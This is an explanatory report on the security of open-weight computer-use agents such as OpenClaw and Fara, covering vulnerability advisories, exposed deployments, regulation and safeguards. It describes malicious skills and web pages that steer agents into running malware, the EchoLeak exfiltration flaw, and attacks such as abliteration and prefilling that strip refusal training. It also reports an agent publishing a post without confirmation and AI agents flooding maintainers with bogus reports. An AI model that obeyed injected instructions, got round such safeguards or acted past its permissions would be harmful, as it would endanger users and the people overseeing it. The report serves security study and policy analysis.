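| Other parts | | 6 |

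Most of these advisories describe familiar programming mistakes that a careful reader of the code can spot. Several chat connections, for instance, recognised trusted users by account details that people can change themselves. Only 11 advisories concern the text the model reads, where prompt injection happens. This doesn't mean prompt injection is rare, because when a model obeys a malicious email, there may be no faulty line of code to report.

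Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the advisories by component and type of attack, so their counts don't show how many of the discoveries depended on public code. Some clearly came from close work on the code. In February, the security company AISLE reported that its AI system had found 15 of the 73 flaws disclosed by then, more than any other source. It also said that millions of people were running OpenClaw and very few were auditing it. AISLE sells this kind of work, so it has a reason to say this, but it did find a fifth of the known flaws in a project with 200,000 stars, which supports the claim.

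Standard security scans would have missed most of the flaws. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, collected 446 OpenClaw advisories that they could trace to the source code. They wrote new detection rules from the 229 older advisories and tested them on the 217 newer ones. Semgrep, a widely used scanner, caught 21.7 percent of the newer flaws with its standard security rules and 66.8 percent with the new rules. For CodeQL, another widely used scanner, the rate rose from 13.8 to 75.1 percent. When the researchers ran the new rules on OpenClaw's current code, people still had to sort through many false alarms. The researchers needed both the public code and the public advisories to write and test the rules.

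The code was also changing too fast for anyone to read it all. Contributors made more than 80,000 commits (saved sets of changes) between November and late August, or about 290 a day.

### The flood of reports

Public scrutiny also produced many mistaken security reports. Between January 10 and April 30, OpenClaw received 1,309 reports, about 12 a day. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Reports marked critical were the least reliable, and 95 of the 109 were invalid. Invalid reports typically described the agent's intended ability to run commands as a vulnerability.

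The project made these judgments itself, and some depend on what it considers normal behaviour. Steinberger says that OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent, so anyone else who can message the agent shares its powers by design. He applies this to *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, and objects that the researchers had turned off OpenClaw's protections. A family that shares one agent might still consider this shared access a flaw. The 746 rejected reports may include a few such cases alongside the nonsense.

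AI wrote many of the bad reports. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes open-source maintainers, most of them volunteers, struggling with vague and mistaken reports from agents, including OpenClaw. OpenClaw's project was therefore receiving bad reports while its agent was producing them for others. Its security policy from February offers no payment for reports and gives low priority to any without steps to reproduce the problem. The policy lists Jamieson O'Reilly under "Security & Trust", so the project had recruited a critic who wrote about the agent's security problems in January.

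Some people skipped the private reporting channel. OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* found tens of security problems posted openly on the project's GitHub page, where attackers could read them before the maintainers had a fix. Others copied existing code contributions to build a reputation, because the maintainers treated the number of accepted contributions as a sign of trust.

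Most of the companies that found important flaws had a commercial reason to look, since depthfirst, Ethiack and AISLE all sell security tools. OpenClaw also had a professional audit, and the project published the results on September 21. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits, working under an OpenAI initiative and with help from AI, confirmed 24 flaws. None was critical, two were of high severity, and the maintainers had already fixed everything that needed action.

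The audit found no critical flaws, which is encouraging because the gateway alone had seven critical advisories in the spring. But it did find 24 flaws in code that had been public for ten months. On September 26, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed another high-severity flaw, a missing permission check in OpenClaw's Slack connection. Neither the audit nor the count of advisories shows how many flaws remain. The fall in reports that Steinberger cites as progress could mean that the code is better or that people are looking less hard.

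The record supports a narrower claim than Raymond's. Making the code public attracted people skilled at finding flaws, some of whom also supplied fixes, and let researchers study the mistakes, but it didn't get the code inspected before people trusted it with their passwords.

### Fixes that users did not install

A fix in the public code protects only the users who install it. Techzine reported in February that most of the copies visible on the internet were still running versions older than 2026.1.29. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, the security company SecurityScorecard judged 63 percent of the copies it observed to be vulnerable. The company also linked 549 of them to earlier breaches, though this doesn't show that the attackers got in through OpenClaw.

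These surveys cover only "exposed" copies, which anyone on the internet can contact. They leave out copies that accept connections only from the computer they run on, so they can't show how quickly people at home updated. Counts of exposed copies also vary widely.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | Exposed copies |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Censys, by the title of the control page | 21,639 |
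| February | SecurityScorecard, first report | 40,214 |
| February | SecurityScorecard, highest figure | 135,000 |
| March 31 | CyberDesserts, from Censys data | 63,070 |
| July | Censys | Fewer than 57,000 |

The January figure is from Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, gives the two figures after SecurityScorecard's first report and concludes that exposure fell by 53 percent in six weeks, probably because warnings worked, but this compares counts from two different companies' scanners. The number nearly tripled between Censys's January count and the March query of its data, although those two searches also used different methods. The July ceiling comes from Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*, who reports that Censys found 113,926 exposed servers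 running the automation program n8n, more than twice as many as for OpenClaw. Exposure may have fallen a little since March, but these figures are poor evidence that it fell sharply.

The scanning companies disagree about why so many copies were exposed. SecurityScorecard blamed a default setting that made OpenClaw accept connections from anywhere on the internet. Censys said the default allowed only local connections and blamed users who had ignored the project's advice. Anyone could settle this by checking the default setting in the version each company examined, which is a modest advantage of public code.

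Warnings about new flaws didn't always reach the people who needed them. GitHub's Dependabot service alerts developers when software they build on has a known flaw, so it wouldn't have helped someone who had simply installed OpenClaw on a laptop. Dependabot also sends no alert for advisories that GitHub hasn't reviewed, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw advisory wave exposes a growing split between GitHub and CVE tracking*. As hundreds of advisories arrived over a few months, the engineer Jerry Gamblin built a public tracker that combined three incomplete lists every hour.

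Attackers can learn from every published fix which part of the old code to study. This is an old problem with public code, and it gets worse when users are slow to update. OpenClaw isn't unusual in having users who update slowly. Among the n8n servers whose version Censys could read, 76 percent were running a release with at least one critical flaw.

### Malicious add-ons

OpenClaw's users can extend it with skills, which are folders of instructions that other people write and share on ClawHub. OpenClaw adds these instructions to the text the model reads and treats them as trustworthy. A skill with no unusual code can therefore do harm by telling the agent to download and run something. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a skill that installed malware in two stages this way without triggering OpenClaw's rules about commands.

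Criminals published malicious skills for the agent. Research that Zhang and colleagues cite had counted more than 300 on ClawHub and similar sites by the spring. On June 25, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another batch, including two programs that steal data from Macs. These attacks were real, unlike most of the laboratory demonstrations of harm by open agents, but the victims were the agent's users.

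Malicious skills got onto the site even though anyone can read a skill before installing it. Few people read a page of instructions for an assistant they got to save time. The project added automatic scanning, with mixed results. In one month around April, its team closed more than 700 moderation cases, about 460 of which were appeals from authors whose harmless skills the scanner had flagged.

### Warnings and restrictions

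Belgium's national cybersecurity centre warned about OpenClaw's flaws in February, stressing how much of a computer the agent can access. China went further on March 11, barring state-run companies and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices and telling bank employees to declare any copies they already had. Meanwhile, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built on it. About half the exposed copies that CyberDesserts counted three weeks later were on the servers of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, where a rule about office computers mostly did not apply.

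SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* argued that the immediate danger was exposed access to people's systems, and that talk of agents acting on their own was a distraction. The project has partly addressed this danger by moving functions out of the core program, to give attackers fewer targets, and improving how it stores passwords. But security still conflicts with convenience. Maintainers told GitHub that users complained when they tightened the limits on which files the agent could access. Version 2.0, released on August 30, made OpenClaw easier to install but still left its sandbox, which confines the agent's commands, off by default.

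### A closed assistant

Outsiders find flaws in closed agents too, as they did with Perplexity's Comet browser in 2025. The security company Aim Security found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's email and documents. EchoLeak let an attacker extract confidential information without the user clicking on anything. Aviatrix, a security vendor, dates Microsoft's fix to June 2025. It also lists a separate flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, with a fix in January 2026.

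| | OpenClaw | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| How outsiders can look for flaws | In the code or in a running copy | By using the service |
| Who can write a fix | Anyone | Microsoft |
| Who has to install it | Each user | Microsoft, on its own servers |
| How outsiders can check it | Read the change, or repeat the attack | Repeat the attack |

Microsoft's clearest advantage is that it can install updates itself, because it hosts the assistant and not because its code is closed. A company that hosted OpenClaw could also update it for its customers, while a closed program on people's own computers would stay out of date until they updated it.

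The difference between OpenClaw's 470 advisories and the two Microsoft flaws does not show that the closed product is safer. Microsoft can find and repair flaws in its own service without disclosing them, so the public total for Copilot is a minimum. OpenClaw may also have more flaws because it does more, with control of a whole computer and connections to 15 chat platforms, or because its contributors wrote it in a hurry. Repair times are also hard to compare. OpenClaw's 51 hours is for one flaw that came with a proposed fix, and the date of Microsoft's patch does not show how long the company had known about the problem.

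## Which safeguards can accompany an open release?

A developer can train an agent to refuse harmful tasks, add confirmation prompts to its harness, test the model before publishing it, and attach conditions to the download. These measures can protect careful users from an agent's mistakes and from attackers. They do much less to stop someone who wants to misuse the agent, because that person controls both the weights and the harness.

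| Safeguard | Where it sits | How a user could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful tasks | Weights | Train or edit the model |
| Training to pause before consequential actions | Weights | Give permission in advance |
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Weights | Supply the missing knowledge |
| Confirmation prompts and permissions | Harness | Change a setting or the code |
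| Isolated machine | User's computer | Run the agent somewhere else |
| Testing an altered version | Decision to release | None, if the developer withholds the weights |
| Gated download | Distribution | Get a copy from someone else |
| Limits on use | Licence | Ignore them and risk legal action |

### Refusals and pauses in Microsoft's Fara models

The six open agents in OS-BLIND never refused a task, but open agents can learn to refuse. Microsoft trained Fara-7B, its small browser agent, to decline harmful requests. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) compares the agent with three others on two sets of harmful tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent refused.

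| Agent | AgentHarm-Chat | WebTailBench-Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B (open) | 94.2 | 81.9 |
| OpenAI's computer-use model (closed) | 84.6 | 69.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (open) | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Agent built on the general model GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking (open) | 3.8 | 17.1 |

AgentHarm-Chat is the fairer comparison, because Microsoft wrote WebTailBench-Refusals and trained Fara-7B on similar data. The successor models, Fara1.5, refused all 111 tasks in WebTailBench-Refusals. However, *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI model wrote some of the training data by varying those same tasks, so the perfect score shows little about how Fara1.5 handles unfamiliar requests.

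Microsoft also trained the models to stop at "critical points", where the agent is about to use personal information in a transaction, send a message on someone's behalf or do something hard to reverse. Awadallah and colleagues tested Fara-7B on 23 tasks using copies of popular websites, and it stopped in time on 19. In two of the other four it only marked an email as read, in the third it liked a post, as the user had asked, and in the fourth it published a post without confirmation. With so few tasks, the true rate of stopping in time could plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 93 percent.

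None of Fara-7B's training examples went past a critical point, so none showed a completed purchase. Fara1.5 can complete a purchase after the user approves it. To train it, Microsoft built six simulated services, including email, a calendar and a marketplace, where irreversible actions had no real consequences. An AI judge then rejected any training example in which the agent went past a critical point without permission.

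Users can also give permission in the original request. If someone supplies all the details for a form and adds "Submit it", Fara1.5 should submit the form without pausing. This is convenient for an honest user, but a fraudster with a stolen identity can give permission the same way.

The harness also controls how the agent's questions are answered. Nobody was available to answer during Microsoft's automated tests, so the harness intercepted each question and sent a fixed reply telling the agent to continue without inventing information or crossing a critical point. Someone else could write a harness that approves every request.

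Microsoft published the Fara1.5 weights under the MIT licence, so anyone may retrain them. Safety and instruction-following examples made up about 0.1 percent of the nearly two million training examples. Further training can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to, so a company that adapts Fara1.5 to its own software should repeat the refusal tests afterwards.

### Training meant to survive tampering

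Some researchers are trying to design safeguards that still work after a user retrains the model. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's training and adjusts the weights so that the attack fails. In another, the developer builds a "self-destructing" model, which is supposed to lose its general abilities if someone trains it on harmful material.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to an attack could defeat defences that had seemed durable in early results. Sometimes shuffling the attacker's training data was enough.

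An attacker may not need to train the model to get around defences against harmful fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested these defences against two methods that need less computation. Abliteration finds a pattern in the model's activations that is linked to refusing and removes it from the weights. Prefilling begins the model's answer with an agreement to help, and the model continues from there. The defences improved safety somewhat, but the harmful knowledge was still in the model and these methods could bring it out. The researchers propose including abliteration in safety training, which made both abliteration and further training less effective as attacks.

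A more basic safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with about 7 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, more than earlier studies had tested, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

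Filtering training data is a weaker safeguard for computer-use agents because they can open a web page and read what their training left out. It is also poorly suited to preventing fraud, since an agent uses the same skills to file a false insurance claim as a true one. A developer can remove papers about pathogens without much harm to a model's other abilities, but removing form-filling skills would also stop an agent from completing legitimate forms.

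It is also hard to tell which defences work best, because researchers have used different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in this field and offers a common set of tests. The paper reports results for nine kinds of tampering applied to 21 open-weight language models. Developers could use the same tests on a computer-use agent, but they would also need to check whether the altered agent could still complete tasks.

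### Confirmation prompts and permissions

A harness can require the user's approval even if the model doesn't output a request for it. In Osaurus, a Mac app for running AI agents, the default setting, Balanced, requires approval before every change, according to Osaurus' *Computer Use*. The Autonomous setting turns off all approval prompts.

Before OpenClaw can control a Mac, several layers must allow it, including OpenClaw's own tool rules and the Mac's permissions for controlling apps and recording the screen. Once the user has switched on control, the agent acts without asking about each step until the permission expires or the user withdraws it. OpenClaw types text one character at a time, so a user can cancel a message partway through, but only if they are watching.

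The provider of a closed agent can run an additional check on its own servers. Google's *Computer use* describes a safety system that can label an action proposed by the model as allowed, blocked or needing the user's approval. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* reports that OpenAI combined refusals and confirmation prompts with active monitoring for its Operator agent. A downloaded model has no such outside check unless the person running it adds one.

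Companies that build on closed models still have to supply much of the protection themselves. OpenAI's guide *Computer use* advises developers to run the agent in an isolated browser or virtual machine, keep a human involved in high-impact actions, and decide beforehand which sites and accounts the agent may use. OpenAI notes in its code examples that the developer's own program must enforce the limits and permission rules. A careful business therefore needs many of the same precautions with a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra as with an open agent.

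### OpenGCUA's requests for approval

A harness can let an agent request approval without enforcing it. The version of OpenGCUA, Alibaba's open harness, for real computers has a function called `ask_user`, which the agent can use to request a login, clarify an instruction or get authorisation for a consequential action. The function runs only when the model calls it, and Zhou, Li and colleagues do not describe any code that would block a purchase or deletion if the model did not call it.

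The prompt used for the OSWorld tests has no rule about purchases or deletions, and it allows the model to ask a question only when essential information is missing. In the trials on real Macs, the bans on buying and booking were part of the task descriptions. For example, a request to compare two Paris hotels ended with an instruction not to book anything. A model usually follows such an instruction, but a malicious web page could cause the model to ignore it.

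Approval is also harder to enforce when an agent writes programs. In one customer-records task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a 64-line program to update the status of 29 sales contacts in a single step. OpenGCUA can show the user a one-sentence description of a program's purpose, but the model writes that description too, so a user who reads nothing else before approving the program is relying on the model to describe it accurately.

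A harness could inspect the agent's program before running it, but a command to click at a set of coordinates doesn't show whether the button there is "Next" or "Buy". The accessibility tree can supply the button's name if the application labels it properly. Limiting what the agent can do is more reliable. For example, an agent cannot spend money from an account with no payment card or delete files to which it has read-only access.

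### Isolated machines

Awadallah and colleagues advise people to run Fara-7B in a sandbox, withhold passwords, restrict the websites it can visit and have someone watch it. In their tests, Fara-7B avoided harm in 9 of 13 tasks involving phishing and other traps. In the other four, it followed links to files on the computer, but the browser's sandbox blocked them.

An isolated machine protects the user's computer much better than it protects their online accounts. With Cua's desktop app, a user can move a signed-in copy of Slack or Chrome into a virtual machine. According to Cua, the login stays encrypted on the user's Mac and reaches the virtual machine only after the user approves. After that, an agent in the virtual machine could send messages as that user. Separate accounts with fewer permissions would reduce this risk but would also limit what the agent can do.

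Old versions of protective software can also become dangerous. Cua warns against running its retired package cuabot, which has known security problems, but existing copies remain on the public download site npm. Like OpenClaw's fixes, the warning helps only people who see it and act on it.

### Testing an altered model before release

None of these protections stops a determined user from changing the weights, so a developer needs to know what the model could do after such changes. OpenAI tried to find out before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They gave it web browsing for the biology tasks and trained it to solve hacking challenges in a programming environment.

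The altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was below the company's threshold for high risk in these areas. The altered model did slightly better than existing open models in biology but did not substantially advance what open models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This approach measures marginal risk more directly than a test of the unaltered model. It also has an advantage over tamper-resistant training, because the developer can still withhold the weights if the results are bad. But OpenAI both ran the test and decided what level of risk was acceptable. The gpt-oss models also work only with text, so the study provides little evidence about agents that operate a screen.

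A worst-case test of a computer-use agent needs a strong harness as well as altered weights. Zhou, Li and colleagues changed only the harness and raised the partial score of Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash on 82 OSWorld 2.1 tasks from 29.6 to 64.9, and that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 28.0 to 57.7. A developer who tested either model with the weaker harness would have badly underestimated its ability. Better harnesses may also appear after the release, so the developer should leave a wide margin between the measured ability and any level it considers dangerous.

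### Smaller models first

Developers can release a weaker model first and watch how people use it. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing four sizes between February and November 2019. It released the largest after finding no strong evidence of misuse of the smaller ones.

XLANG released the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OpenCUA about two months before the 72-billion-parameter version. The delay gave outsiders time to test the smaller agents, whether or not XLANG intended it as a safeguard. But two months is a short time to detect fraud, and small agents often fail to finish harmful tasks, so seeing no misuse of a smaller agent is weak evidence that a larger one won't be misused.

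### Gated downloads and licences

*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a gated download for Apertus 1.5, a pair of general models from Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the weights. The system records their agreement and lets the developers send them updates. Apertus isn't a specialised computer-use agent, but a developer of one could use the same system.

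The contact list of people who downloaded the model may be more useful than their agreement to the policy, because a malicious user can accept the policy and ignore it. If researchers find a serious weakness, the developers can use the list to tell those people directly. However, the weights have an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows redistribution, so others can get a copy from someone on the list without accepting the policy or giving their own contact details.

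Xu and colleagues also released versions of Apertus from earlier stages of training, which researchers can use to study how each stage changed the model. But anyone who wants a model without the final safety training can download an earlier version instead of having to remove that training. A developer who releases both the earlier and final versions has to judge the risk of the least restricted one.

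Licences can forbid uses such as fraud or surveillance. These terms give a developer grounds to act against a company that openly breaks them, and a business with lawyers will probably take them seriously. But an anonymous fraudster is already breaking the law and has little reason to fear a breach of contract. Restrictions can also make a developer ineligible for some legal exemptions that the European Union reserves for models under free and open-source licences.

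### European Union law

The EU AI Act treats models and the systems built from them differently. Article 2 exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, with exceptions that include prohibited practices, high-risk uses and systems that must tell people they are dealing with AI. An open agent that a company supplies for screening job applicants, for instance, would still have to meet the rules for high-risk systems.

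Article 53 exempts developers of open general-purpose models from preparing the technical documentation that the Act requires from others for regulators and for companies that build on their models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify, although narrow restrictions for safety may be acceptable.

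The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some requirements, but not if they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public.

A rough calculation shows where Apertus falls. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and has trained on about 17 trillion tokens, counting both generations. At six operations per parameter per token, the total is

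6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is about 70 percent of the threshold. Most specialised computer-use agents are smaller and probably fall well below it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and may consider factors such as the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. An unusually capable small agent could therefore come under the stricter rules.

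Developers who adapt someone else's model usually have fewer duties. The Commission's guidelines treat them as the provider of a new model only if they use more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Microsoft made Fara1.5-27B by training Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on 64 B200 graphics processors for about five days, which is at most about 6 × 10²² operations at the processors' full rated speed. If Alibaba trained the original on 10 trillion tokens, a modest assumption for a recent model, Microsoft added about 4 percent. The rules for general-purpose models therefore apply mainly to the developer of the original, even though Microsoft's training turned it into a specialised browser agent.

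### Chinese and US policy

China's proposed export controls could affect many open agents, because developers in other countries often start from Chinese models, as Microsoft did. On October 16, 2026, the government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers. The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website, app or programming interface.

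People could therefore keep using the Qwen and Kimi weights that are already public. Future releases are less certain, because the draft offers simpler licensing for open-source exports but might still require the developer of a restricted model to get approval before publishing it. China's commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable and says preventing misuse is one of its aims. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

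The US government has encouraged open weights. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor the risks of open models but found too little evidence to justify restricting them. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for government support for open models and leaves the release decision to developers. The plan also asks CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 inform people about the risks, but they don't stop anyone from downloading the weights.

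California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, has no general exemption for open-weight models. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish information about a new model when they release it and report serious safety incidents. The threshold is far above the computing used for small agents such as Fara1.5.

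### Lighter or stricter rules

One argument for lighter rules is the lack of evidence that open agents have added much harm. Heavy paperwork would also burden universities and small companies most, and they produce much of the public research on these agents. Many useful protections, such as separate accounts and isolated machines, depend on the person running the agent, whether its weights are open or closed.

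Supporters of stricter rules can answer that misuse of open agents is hard to trace and that a release is permanent. If a government waits for clear evidence of harm, people will already have copies. Open models may also reach a dangerous level soon. *TamperBench* cites warnings from leading developers of closed models that their models may already be crossing critical capability thresholds, and an estimate that the best open models are several months behind.

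Rules based on training compute suit this problem poorly. Fara1.5-27B probably falls below the EU threshold, yet it scored 72.3 percent on the browser test Online-Mind2Web, compared with 58.3 percent for OpenAI's older Operator. A threshold low enough to include Fara would also cover many models that pose little danger. Under a national ban, people could still download agents from developers in other countries.

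There is a stronger case for requiring developers to test altered versions of their most capable models. The cost would fall on developers that can afford it, and the testing would happen while they could still withhold the weights. For computer-use agents, regulators would first need a test that measures abilities such as fraud and account theft, which OpenAI's study of biology and cybersecurity did not cover. They would also have to decide how much added harm should block a release.
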